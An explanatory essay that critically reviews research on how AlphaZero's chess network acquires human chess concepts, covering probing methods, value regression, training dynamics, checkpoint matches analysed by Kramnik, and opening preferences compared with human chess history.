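McGrath and colleagues' preprint also confusingly calls the fading material concept the "piece count difference", although the function it cites is Stockfish's middlegame material score. That score combines a weighted count of the pieces with terms that depend on the position. The classical material difference, by contrast, becomes easier to predict with depth. The two measures must largely agree, so any probe that predicts the classical difference also predicts, after rescaling, the part of Stockfish's score that correlates with it. The part that fades should therefore mostly be the rest of the score, such as the terms that depend on the position.

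McGrath and colleagues offer the usual two explanations for a falling score, that later blocks discard the information after using it or encode it nonlinearly. In both cases, they argue, the concepts are probably intermediate results that help later blocks but don't feed directly into the choice of move or the value estimate. The heads that produce these two outputs are simple and can do little to decode a complicated encoding after block 20, which supports this argument.

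A residual network keeps information unless a later block cancels or overwrites it. McGrath and colleagues measured how individual activations vary with the pieces on the board, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games, and found examples of information being kept and of it being replaced. One activation on the square e4 signals opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. Another on the same square signals an opposing bishop in the first layer, later an opposing pawn on e4, and finally a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

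The material difference suggests that scores may also fade because the information, though still linear, is spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use. Researchers could test this by penalizing the squares of the weights, which allows many small weights. If the scores in the late blocks recovered, the network would have kept the information in linear form.

In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan suggested, from AlphaZero's games, that it judges material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues present the drop in the imbalance score as evidence that this difference also exists inside the network. But the score's early peak means that the network does compute something similar to Stockfish's imbalance score, and the later drop has several possible causes besides a difference in judgement. McGrath and colleagues also describe the drop inconsistently, saying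 in one passage that it appears after 100,000 steps and in another that it is present throughout training.

Researchers often inspect only the last layer of a network, which would have missed all three of these scores because the concepts fade in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that human concepts also weaken in the deeper layers of a chess transformer, a different type of network from AlphaZero's.

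### Concepts with flat profiles

Some concepts score low at every depth. One is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop, which applies only when the player has a single bishop. Players care about this because such pawns obstruct the bishop. A few other concepts score close to zero at every depth, and a disproportionate share of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns.

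McGrath and colleagues again suspect the penalty on the probe's weights, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe may need more weights to keep track of them. How well this explanation works depends on the concept. If a block marked every isolated pawn with an activation of 1 on the pawn's square, a probe could count these pawns with a weight of 1 on each of 48 squares. For a yes/no concept, where λ is at least 0.01, the penalty would be at least 0.48, which is more than the error of 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. For a count, λ can be as low as 0.003, so the penalty can be as low as 0.14. If the count had a variance of 1, the probe would then do better to use all 48 weights.

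The penalty is therefore a more convincing explanation for yes/no pawn concepts than for pawn counts, unless the network marks the pawns with very small activations. The count of pawns on the bishop's colour is also harder to read because the network has to compare each pawn's square colour with the bishop's before a linear probe can use the result, and AlphaZero may never do so.

Other concepts, such as each side's classical material, have high scores at every depth and throughout training. McGrath and colleagues explain that such concepts are easy to predict from the input or have few possible values. If a concept had the same value in every position, r-squared would be 0 divided by 0, which some statistical software reports as a perfect 1.

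### The probe's largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. The total score involves judgement, so some errors might come from what they call a "difference of opinion" between AlphaZero and Stockfish. If the errors were just noise, these positions should have nothing in common.

They used the probe for block 10 after a million training steps, where its accuracy was highest, and calculated the squared error for every test position:

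ε = (c − ĉ)²

The researchers then selected the 0.05% of test positions, about 15 of 30,000, where the probe's prediction ĉ was furthest from Stockfish's total score c. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score was, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

An exchange of queens shows how such an error can arise. Suppose material was equal until Black's queen captured White's. White can restore equality by recapturing on the next move, but is nine points behind until then, and Stockfish's evaluation counts the queen as lost. The probe predicts a better score for White, apparently because AlphaZero's activations already reflect the coming recapture. In the preprint, the authors add that White could often take the queen without any exchange, while in the journal version they describe all 12 captures as part of an exchange.

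This could also explain why most of the errors are in the same direction. Halfway through an exchange, the player to move has just lost a piece. If "White" means the player to move, as it does in some of the study's other diagrams, these errors will favour White.

Stockfish as a whole accounts for the recapture, because it searches further during an exchange and evaluates the position after the captures are over. The blog post *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero* explains that the handwritten evaluation can ignore captures on the next move because the search normally handles them.

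AlphaZero has no such rule for exchanges. McGrath and colleagues write that its simulations run to a fixed depth, although in the search described earlier, a simulation ends when it reaches a new position. Either way, a simulation can end in the middle of an exchange, and the network's value estimate will mislead the search unless it allows for the recapture. Training also encourages the network to allow for recaptures, because the value head learns to predict the result of the game, and a player about to win back a queen is not necessarily losing.

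The 12 errors have another possible explanation. An imperfect probe tends to underestimate extreme scores, and a missing queen produces an extreme score. Since strong players often resign after losing a queen for nothing, many positions with a missing queen in a collection of human games may come from the middle of an exchange. The 12 positions might then stand out because of their extreme scores, even if AlphaZero's activations held no information about the recapture.

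The preprint includes some evidence that extreme scores alone don't cause such large errors. McGrath and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that draws a two-dimensional map on which positions with similar activations tend to be close together. The positions with the largest errors formed clusters, but many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained none of them. A more direct test would compare the 12 positions with others that have equally extreme scores but no queen to capture.

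This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint the authors tried, and they didn't adjust the cutoff. They still consider the example exceptional and expect many of the errors for other concepts to be simple failures of the probe.

### Looking one move ahead

Unlike check, which depends only on the current position, a mate threat depends on a move the opponent could make and whether the king could then escape. The 12 errors likewise suggest that the network takes account of a capture that hasn't happened yet. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network has learned to look at least one move ahead, instead of leaving this entirely to the search. In the journal version, they write more cautiously that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

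Training encourages the network to anticipate the consequences of moves, because this helps the policy head predict which moves the search will choose. One of the patterns McGrath and colleagues found in layer 3 seems to represent how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges.

This is look-ahead only in a modest sense. The activations contain information about what a single move could lead to, but the network may get it by recognising patterns in the current position, such as an attacked queen or a king trapped behind its own pawns, without representing the position after the move. The probe for mate threats might also work partly by detecting related features, such as an exposed king with enemy pieces nearby.

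There is evidence of longer look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a simple probe predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025) finds in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

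## When in training do the concepts appear and begin to count in the evaluation?

Most concepts become decodable early in training. In many of the what-when-where plots, the probes score low at every depth until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the million-step run, and then improve quickly. McGrath and colleagues give the most detail for Stockfish's total score. The probes hardly predict it at first, improve substantially only after 16,000 steps, pass an r-squared of 0.75 by 64,000 and level off at 128,000, about 13% of the way through the run.

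These timings are approximate. The reported training steps mostly double (8k, 16k, 32k, 64k, 128k). If the tested checkpoints were spaced the same way, a rise first seen at 32k could have begun any time after 16k, so "after 16k" and "around 32k" may well describe the same rise.

Some concepts follow a different timetable. Each side's classical material can be decoded from the start of training, while probes for the bishop pair score highest very late. Probes predict Stockfish's threats score better at first, then worse as AlphaZero becomes stronger.

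The authors report "remarkable consistency" in how the concepts developed across their two training runs, so the timing is unlikely to depend on the random starting point. Both runs used the same settings, though, so they don't show whether the timing would change under different ones.

### Predicting the evaluation from concepts

A concept can be decodable without making any difference to how AlphaZero evaluates a position. To find out which concepts track the evaluation, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of the prediction. A probe predicts a concept from the activations, whereas value regression predicts the output of the value head from a handful of concepts:

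v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the values of the concepts in a position, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and v̂ is the prediction. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the range of the value head, whose last step is also a tanh. Tanh hardly changes small numbers but compresses large ones, so 0.2 stays at about 0.20 while 1.9 becomes 0.96.

For each checkpoint, the researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, to make the average size of the error as small as possible:

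(1/N) Σ |v̂ₙ − vₙ|

Here vₙ is the value head's output for position n. This is an L1 loss, which is different from the L1 penalty on the probes. Value regression has no such penalty. Each concept has the same value in a given position at every checkpoint, so a lasting change in the regression weights must come from the value head.

McGrath and colleagues found that minimising the squared errors, the more usual choice, systematically underestimated the weights of the pieces. The reason may be positions halfway through an exchange of queens, where one player is nine points behind but the value head may output something close to 0. If the formula predicts −0.95 and the value head outputs 0, the error is 19 times as large as an error of 0.05, but its square is 361 times as large. A few positions like this could therefore lower the queen's weight a lot when the fit uses squares.

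### The value of the pieces

The first set contained only simple concepts, the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers excluded positions where all five differences were zero, since these can't help determine the weights of the five piece types. They then divided every weight by the pawn's weight to get the value of each piece in pawns.

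In an earlier study, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues applied the same formula to positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself. They fitted it to the results of the games instead of the value head, minimizing squared error. In the table below, the values in pawns are theirs, but the raw weights assume an invented pawn weight of 0.2.

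| Piece | Raw weight | Value in pawns | Conventional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.200 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 0.610 | 3.05 | 3 |
| Bishop | 0.666 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Rook | 1.126 | 5.63 | 5 |
| Queen | 1.900 | 9.50 | 9 |

If a player is a rook ahead and two pawns behind, and the constant b is 0, the sum is 1.126 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.726. Its tanh is 0.62, a clear advantage. The pawn's weight determines how much a given lead changes the prediction. Dividing all the weights by the pawn's weight removes that information and leaves only their ratios.

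The formula doesn't always produce the textbook values. Tomašev and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on a chess variant in which pawns can move sideways. Pawns are much stronger in that game, so the other pieces were worth fewer of them, with a knight worth 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92.

In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the piece values approach the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. The ratios to the pawn's weight at very early checkpoints probably mean little, because that weight starts near zero and dividing by a tiny, uncertain number can give almost any result.

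### Which of Stockfish's concepts carry weight

For the second set, McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's phased differences: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. These scores vary by very different amounts, so the researchers divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the mean, to make the concepts' weights comparable. If mobility had a standard deviation of 0.5 pawns, for instance, an advantage of 0.5 would become 1, and mobility's weight would be the effect of a typical advantage.

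The preprint and the journal version give different timetables for these weights:

| Concept | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Begins to be used at 16k | Differs from zero at 2k |
| Space | Emerges late, with a fairly low weight | Differs from zero at 2k |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Used from 32k | Differ from zero only after 8k; grow substantially from 32k |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Tiny weight at 32k, then about zero |

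The journal version and the preprint disagree mostly because they define the beginning differently. In the journal version, a concept begins to matter when its weight differs from zero with 95% confidence, judged from three training runs with three samples each. A weight can pass this test while still very small. The preprint seems to use the point when a weight becomes large enough to notice. Material could easily have a tiny weight that passes the test at 2k and a substantial one at 16k. Both versions also state that the network learns the importance of material mostly between 10k and 30k and refines it afterwards.

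Space is among the first concepts to emerge in one account and among the last in the other. Perhaps its weight was small but detectable from the beginning and grew only later. The paper doesn't discuss the difference, so it is safest to treat the date for space as uncertain. The later arrival of king safety, threats and mobility is better supported because both accounts agree on it. Kramnik's reading of games between checkpoints also puts material before king safety.

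AlphaZero's evaluation could still depend on which pieces are on the board, such as a bishop pair, even though the weight on imbalance is near zero. Material and imbalance both depend on the numbers of pieces, and when two concepts overlap, the fit can assign most of their shared effect to one of them. The other's weight then reflects only what it adds.

*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) suggests an explanation for why material would come first, based on experiments with chess on small boards. A program that moves almost at random wins mainly by reaching checkmate by chance. The side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to do this, so counting pieces predicts the winner even when neither side has any skill.

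This fits the timing of 2k training steps, when AlphaZero had replaced the network that generates its games only once or twice. Nearly all the games it had learned from by then were random or nearly random.

A small weight early in training may be correct. If both copies of the program regularly give pieces away, being a knight ahead may barely improve the chances of winning, so a good prediction should stay close to zero. An exposed king also matters little against an opponent that can't attack it. The weights may therefore grow partly because AlphaZero learns the concepts better and partly because the concepts come to matter more in its games.

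### Decodable and weighted

A concept can "emerge" by becoming decodable or by becoming weighted, meaning that it helps to predict the value head's output. Neither implies the other, but in AlphaZero the two often happen at about the same time. The weights on king safety, threats and mobility grow substantially from 32k training steps, when the probes for many concepts also improve sharply.

Each side's classical material can be decoded even from the untrained network, although at that stage none of the concept weights differs reliably from zero. Imbalance can be decoded from the early blocks of the trained network but has almost no weight in the evaluation.

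A concept can also have a detectable weight in the evaluation when a probe can barely decode it. At 2k, material already has a detectable weight, although the probes for most concepts still score low. Suppose the network calculates a number equal to 0.1 × m plus other influences, where m is the material difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the other influences are unrelated to m and also have a standard deviation of 1. Material then accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 1.01, so a probe that had only this number would predict material with an r-squared of about 0.01. But an ordinary linear fit on 100,000 positions would estimate the weight of 0.1 with a standard error of only about 0.003.

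Block 20 must contain everything that affects the evaluation, but perhaps in a form that a sparse linear probe detects poorly. For example, the probe predicts Stockfish's material score less accurately in the later blocks, even though material still predicts the value head's output well. But a concept's weight doesn't prove that the value head uses the concept itself, since the value head might respond to something correlated with it.

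### How much depends on the training settings

McGrath and colleagues warn that the timings they report depend on how they trained the program. They single out how often the newest network takes over generating games, which was every 1,000 steps, and write that familiar opening moves would appear at a different point in training if this happened more or less often. The same should apply to the concepts, because the network learns from games, and the games improve only when a better network starts to play them.

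They also rule out the explanation that learning starts slowly because the network spends a long time on random games, which would teach it little about good chess. Training begins with a buffer of a million positions from completely random games, but these fill only 244 batches of 4,096, so they run out before step 250. By step 25,000, when familiar openings begin to become more common, AlphaZero has replaced the game-playing network 25 times.

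The researchers used only the settings that had produced the strongest version of AlphaZero, so they didn't test how much the timing would change with other settings.

The timing differed between two networks in Hammersborg and Strümke's experiments. They trained one network on a 4 × 5 board and a larger network on a 6 × 6 board, and used the same kind of probe for four yes/no concepts. Training on the small board lasted 100 rounds of 250 games each. That network first came to represent having more material, then threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds and mate threats after about 50. In the larger network, the probes could detect material and mate threats before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which can preserve information from the input even without training.

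Material comes before threats on the small board, much as it does in AlphaZero's evaluation, but mate threats appear halfway through the run instead of in the first few per cent. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) also places the improvement in using concepts about halfway through training, in the board game Hex. These percentages depend on how long the researchers chose to continue training, so a figure such as 3% isn't a property of chess itself.

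The learning rate may also matter. In the runs studied, it again started at 0.2 but fell tenfold four times, after 100k, 300k, 500k and 700k steps. The first drop is close in time to several of the changes described so far. By 128k, the probe scores for Stockfish's total score have levelled off and the piece values are approaching the conventional ones. According to one of the authors' two accounts, the imbalance score also begins to fade in the later blocks after 100k. McGrath and colleagues don't connect these changes with the learning rate, and the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

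It is plausible, though. A high learning rate keeps the parameters moving, and a lower one lets them settle. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019), a drop in the learning rate is often followed by a rise in the engine's rating. The post charts the rating of one of the project's runs after a drop to 0.02, the value AlphaZero's learning rate also reaches at 100k steps. A direct test would be to retrain AlphaZero with the first drop at 200k steps and see whether the later changes move with it.

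The learning rate also makes the early steps count for more than their number suggests. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps gives a rough measure of how far training could move the parameters:

| Steps | Learning rate | Sum over these steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100k | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| 100k–300k | 0.02 | 4,000 |
| 300k–500k | 0.002 | 400 |
| 500k–700k | 0.0002 | 40 |
| 700k–1,000k | 0.00002 | 6 |

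The first tenth of the run accounts for 82% of the total, and the first 32,000 steps for 26%. This measure is crude, because the size of an adjustment also depends on the errors the network makes, and small adjustments can improve its play a good deal. Even so, it makes the early rise seem less early. The first drop in the learning rate can't explain the rise, which begins while the rate is still 0.2.

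### Was there a sudden transition?

In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues compare AlphaZero's rapid early development, especially the shift in its openings between 25k and 60k training steps, with "phase transition"-like changes in language models. They mean that certain basic abilities develop within a short part of a long training process.

The comparison is with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how language models learn to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Part of this ability comes from induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

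Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) into training. For the large models, this is perhaps 1–2% of the way through. More than 75% of the models' final benefit from earlier text develops in the same period, and the change produces a visible bump in the curve of overall error. The researchers checked that this period didn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate. When they altered the models' design to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that a sudden drop in error coincided with the formation of induction heads.

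There is much less evidence for a transition in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues haven't identified a component that forms at 32k, or changed the network's design to shift when the transition happens. Their case rests mainly on the shape of the curves, which depends partly on how the curves are drawn.

The journal version plots the first-move preferences against training steps on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width, and the checkpoints named for the concepts follow a similar pattern. On such a scale, steady progress can look like a sudden take-off. Suppose that a probe's score increased by the same amount with every step and reached 0.75 at 64k. It would be 0.02 at 2k, 0.09 at 8k, 0.19 at 16k and 0.38 at 32k. The plot would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, although nothing had sped up. The actual score for Stockfish's total did speed up somewhat,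 since it rose substantially only after 16k, but less dramatically than a logarithmic plot would suggest. (Olsson and colleagues have a similar problem with their large models, for which they had only 15 points in time.)

The probes can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose that a block marks some feature on each of the 64 squares with an activation of size a, and that the probe has to count the marks. To keep the calculation simple, let the count have a variance of 1, and leave out the constant. With the same weight w on every square, the probe minimises

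(wa − 1)² + 64λw

The first term is the error from counting too little, and the second is the penalty. If a is at most 32λ, the best weight is zero and so is the score. Above that, the best weight gives

r² = 1 − (32λ/a)²

With λ at 0.003, the lowest value tested, an activation of 0.1 gives an r-squared of 0.08, while 0.2 gives 0.77 and 0.4 gives 0.94. If the activations only grew from 0.1 to 0.2 over thousands of steps, the plot would show a concept going from nearly absent to clearly present.

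Value regression has no penalty, so this can't explain why the weights on king safety, threats and mobility also grow from 32k. AlphaZero's evaluation does change in this period. But the cause may be different from the one in language models, which learn from a fixed collection of text. AlphaZero creates its own training data, so a slightly better evaluation leads to better searches and better games, which then improve the evaluation further. This feedback could speed up learning across many concepts at once, without any single component suddenly forming.

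## Did the network's play improve in the same order?

During training, AlphaZero's evaluation starts to take account of material before king safety. If this affects its play, early versions should lose games by losing pieces, and later ones by misjudging attacks. McGrath and colleagues looked at this by generating 100 games between each of three pairs of checkpoints from a single training run: 16,000 and 32,000 steps, 32,000 and 64,000, and 64,000 and 128,000. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author of the study, analysed the games and described how the versions differed before seeing the paper's other results.

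AlphaZero plays these games using both its network and search, whereas the probes and the value regression examine the network alone. A weakness in its play may therefore come from the network or from the search.

### The matches

Each version easily beat the one with half as much training:

| Pairing | Later version's wins | Draws | Later version's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k against 32k | 100 | 0 | 0 |
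| 32k against 64k | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| 64k against 128k | 52 | 20 | 8 |

The figures in the last row add up to 80 games, not 100, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, helps to work out what probably happened to the other 20. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives its formula for the score a player can expect:

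E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's lead in rating points, and E is the average score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. Against the 32k version, the 64k version scored 79 + 20/2 = 89 points in 100 games, so E is 0.89. Solving for D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363

Glickman puts expert level among human players at about 2,000 points and world class at about 2,500, so 363 points is a large gap. The 100–0 result doesn't correspond to any finite gap, because the formula's expected score never reaches 1. If the 32k version had drawn one of those games, the gap would have been about 920 points.

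For the last pairing, the gap is 263 points if the 128k version won all the missing games, 164 if it drew them and 85 if it lost them. Later matches between the same two versions gave gaps of 152 and 123, depending on the openings. Draws fit these gaps best, so the true result was probably 52 wins, 40 draws and 8 losses. Whatever the missing results were, each doubling of the training brought a smaller gain than the one before.

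### Kramnik's reading

Kramnik found the first pairing easiest to describe. The 16k version had "a crude understanding of material value" and misjudged material in complex positions, so it sometimes lost pieces in bad exchanges. The 32k version had a solid grasp of material and took advantage of these mistakes.

Kramnik thought the main difference between the 32k and 64k versions was their understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions, for instance when one side has given up material for an attack. The 32k version sometimes underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices. It also overestimated its own attacks and ended up in losing positions. But he added that the 64k version seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

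The main difference between the 64k and 128k versions was again king safety. The 128k version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material that the 64k version had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less of a difference in positional play and endgames.

This order agrees with the value regression. Doggers points out that in the regression plot, the weight on material eventually declines while mobility and king safety become more important, which also fits the sacrifices.

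The piece values approach the conventional ones only after 128k training steps, long after Kramnik credits AlphaZero with a solid grasp of material. These may be compatible, since a program that values a rook at four pawns instead of five will still avoid losing a rook for nothing. McGrath and colleagues describe the second stage as being about "mobility", which they take to include king safety, attack and defence. Kramnik's published comments discuss attacks and the king but don't mention mobility, so they offer little support for the timing of that concept.

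A bigger problem is that material mistakes would probably stand out first in almost any learner's games, whatever order it learned the concepts in. A player who loses a rook early usually loses the game, so subtler faults don't affect the result. Even if the 32k version understood king safety much better than the 16k version, games decided by lost pieces would hardly show it. The value regression doesn't have this problem, because it estimates the weights of all the concepts at once from the same positions, so it is the stronger evidence for the order of learning.

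Kramnik's reading adds details that a probe's score can't provide. For example, he observed that the 32k version overestimates its own attacks and underestimates its opponent's. He could also use his own understanding of king safety, which is richer than Stockfish's formula.

But Kramnik's assessment is one person's judgement of games from one training run, and another grandmaster might have stressed something else. He hadn't seen the probe results, but he almost certainly knew which version was stronger, because the results of the games showed it. He also can't tell from a game what the network encodes. The 16k version might lose a piece because the network misvalues it, or because the search stopped before the last capture in an exchange.

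### Tactical and positional openings

Kramnik also remarked that tactical skill seems to come before positional skill, which Doggers compares to the way people learn chess. Tactics are short, forcing sequences, such as a check that also attacks the queen. Positional play is about lasting features, such as weak pawns or a badly placed bishop. The comparison between 64k and 128k fits this remark, since AlphaZero's handling of attacks changed more than its positional play. However, its positional play might have changed little either because AlphaZero had not yet learned it or because it already had.

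In the preprint, the authors followed up the remark with ten openings that tend to lead to tactical games and ten that tend to lead to positional ones. The tactical set included the Najdorf, a line of the Sicilian Defence (1. e4 c5) in which Black exchanges the c-pawn for White's d-pawn and then plays 5... a6, and the King's Indian, in which Black lets White occupy the centre and often attacks the king later. The positional set included the Queen's Gambit Declined (1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6) and the Berlin Defence, in which Black answers the Ruy Lopez with 3... Nf6 and the queens often leave the board early. The checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set in each pairing. The last column gives the score that corresponds to each gap under the Elo formula:

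| Pairing | Openings | Elo gap | Later version's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k against 64k | Tactical | 365 | 89.1% |
| 32k against 64k | Positional | 343 | 87.8% |
| 64k against 128k | Tactical | 152 | 70.6% |
| 64k against 128k | Positional | 123 | 67.0% |

In both pairings, the extra training helped more in the tactical openings. Doggers reports that the researchers treat this as circumstantial evidence and call for more work on the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills.

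The caution is justified, because the differences are small. If draws were about as common as in the earlier matches, the 22-point difference in the first pairing has a standard error of about 17, so it could easily be chance. The 29-point difference in the second has a standard error of about 12, so chance is a less likely explanation, at least if the games are independent. But each set has only ten openings. If the two versions had drawn every game in one of the positional openings, and had the same results in the other nine as in the tactical set, this would account for more than half of the 29 points.

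Draws are a problem more generally, because quiet openings tend to produce more of them. Let d be the share of games that end in a draw, and q the stronger version's share of the games that somebody wins. Its score is then

E = ½ + (1 − d)(q − ½)

Every extra draw pulls the score towards ½ and shrinks the Elo gap, even if q stays the same. Suppose that 40% of the tactical games between 64k and 128k were draws. The 128k version, which scored 70.6%, would then have won about 84% of the decisive games. If it won the same share of decisive games in the positional openings but half of all games there were draws, it would score about 67%, and the extra draws would account for the whole observed difference. In the first pairing, an increase in draws from 20% to 23% would be enough to account for the difference.

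Glickman writes that about 95% of games between top-rated correspondence chess players are draws. Even a player who won every other game would score only 52.5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 17 points. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains that counting a draw as half a win builds an assumption about draws into the ratings, although descriptions of the system don't state it.

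People who test chess engines choose their openings with this in mind. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a GitHub discussion about testing Stockfish, a contributor explains that the testers use unbalanced openings to reduce draws. The contributor also played 1,000 games between two copies of the engine, one searching twice as many positions as the other. The copy with the larger search won 416, drew 462 and lost 122. The contributor estimated that about a quarter of the openings were so one-sided that doubling the search did not change the combined result of a pair of games. The measured gap between two players therefore depends partly on the openings.

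Even if the result is real, it's unclear that it supports Kramnik's remark. If AlphaZero learned tactics first and positional play later, the positional openings should at some point show the larger gain, but they don't between 32k and 128k. Perhaps the change comes later in training, but finding out would require running the same test on later checkpoints. The two skills are also hard to separate by opening, because a missed fork can still decide a game from a quiet opening.

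### Would a deeper search explain it?

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" suggests that the improvement comes from the network's prior over moves. As training makes the prior less uniform, the search uses its simulations on fewer moves and can follow them further. This should help most in tactical positions, where a single line may decide the game.

The rule for choosing moves, which Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* calls PUCT, makes this plausible. In its basic form, the search follows the move with the highest value of

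Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P its prior, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the current position, and c a constant. If all the moves look equally good, the search tries them roughly in proportion to their priors. With 30 equally likely moves in every position, there are 30 × 30 = 900 ways to play just two plies, too many for 800 simulations to cover. With only three likely moves in every position, 800 simulations can cover all 3⁶ = 729 lines of six plies.

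But the search goes deeper only by skipping other moves. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who created the Go program Leela Zero, wrote in *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (2017), a mailing-list discussion of Go programs, that in practice the search doesn't try moves with a prior below about 0.1%. He still regularly saw positions where such a move was the winning one, especially in tactical situations. A less uniform prior therefore helps tactical play only if the network has learned which moves are worth searching.

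The timing doesn't clearly favour the explanation either. At the start of the game, the prior shifts towards a few moves mainly between 25k and 60k. If the same were true in other positions, the advantage in tactical openings should have been largest between 32k and 64k. It was 22 points in that interval and 29 points between 64k and 128k, but these figures are too imprecise to rule the explanation out. Better evaluation could also explain the results. The 128k version, as Kramnik described it, could recognise which attacks would fail, which would help in sharp openings even if it searched no deeper.

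Researchers could separate the two by making the 128k version's prior more uniform without changing its value head, then repeating the matches. If the explanation is right, its results should worsen more in the tactical openings. They could also vary the number of simulations, but they would need many games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested three checkpoints of a small chess program against Stockfish. The latest was 16 points stronger than the earliest with 64 simulations per move, but 52 points weaker with 400. Each estimate came from only 100 games, so both differences could be chance.

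Leela Chess Zero's early history seems to contradict the idea that tactics come first. In ChessBase's *Leela Chess Zero AlphaZero for the PC* (2018), a tester gave the two-month-old engine 100 easy tactical positions. It solved 41, while Firefly, a conventional engine rated 2250, solved 94. Leela then beat Firefly 10–0. According to the project's documentation, Leela also misses fairly shallow tactics for an engine of its strength. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, a capturing tactic in Go that human novices pick up quickly.

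These comparisons are with other players, but Kramnik's remark was about the order in which one program learns. Leela might have learned tactics before positional play and still have been worse at tactics than a conventional engine, which checks far more moves. Its network was also much smaller than AlphaZero's, with 10 blocks instead of 20, and had trained on 8.2 million games instead of 44 million. A more direct test would be to give every AlphaZero checkpoint the same tactical and positional exercises, with and without search, and see which scores rise first.

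## Did its opening preferences follow the path of human chess history?

AlphaZero's opening preferences mostly did not follow the path of human chess history. In the oldest recorded games, White nearly always began with 1. e4, and other first moves took centuries to become common. AlphaZero started with all the first moves about equally likely and then concentrated on a few. McGrath and colleagues call these "two different paths to mastery" and write that the reason for the difference is unclear. At least part of the difference comes from what the human and AlphaZero data contain.

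### The human games

The human games come from ChessBase's Mega Database, and the earliest one took place in Valencia in 1475. The sample is very uneven:

| Period | Games |
|---|---|
| 1400–1800 | 135 |
| 1800–1850 | 1,175 |
| 1850–1900 | 9,615 |
| Each decade from 1900 | About 10,000 |

For the decades up to 1970, the researchers picked games at random from those that lasted at least 20 moves. For later decades, they took the games of the highest-rated players. A change in opening habits around 1970 could therefore come from this change in sampling.

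In these games, 1. e4 lost its early dominance but remained popular. The move 1. d4 gained ground in the early twentieth century, followed by 1. c4 and 1. Nf3, which are more flexible because they let White decide later where to put the central pawns.

McGrath and colleagues took AlphaZero's prior at the starting position from checkpoints of three training runs. The human figures count moves that people played, while the prior is calculated before any search, so the two aren't quite the same kind of data. In a competitive game, AlphaZero's first moves would vary much less than the prior suggests.

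### Counting the options

The researchers summarise each set of first-move preferences by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share or probability of move i, and the sum runs over all legal moves. White has 20 at the start, two for each of the eight pawns and two for each knight. If all 20 are equally likely, each p is 1/20 and H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If White always plays the same move, H is 0.

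Raising 2 to the power H converts the entropy into a number of equally likely moves, so an entropy of 2 bits corresponds to four moves. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* uses the same conversion to estimate how many candidate moves the network considers in a position.

| First-move preferences | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, first run, 1,000k steps | 2.76 | 6.8 |
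| AlphaZero, second run, 1,000k steps | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero, third run, 1,000k steps | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

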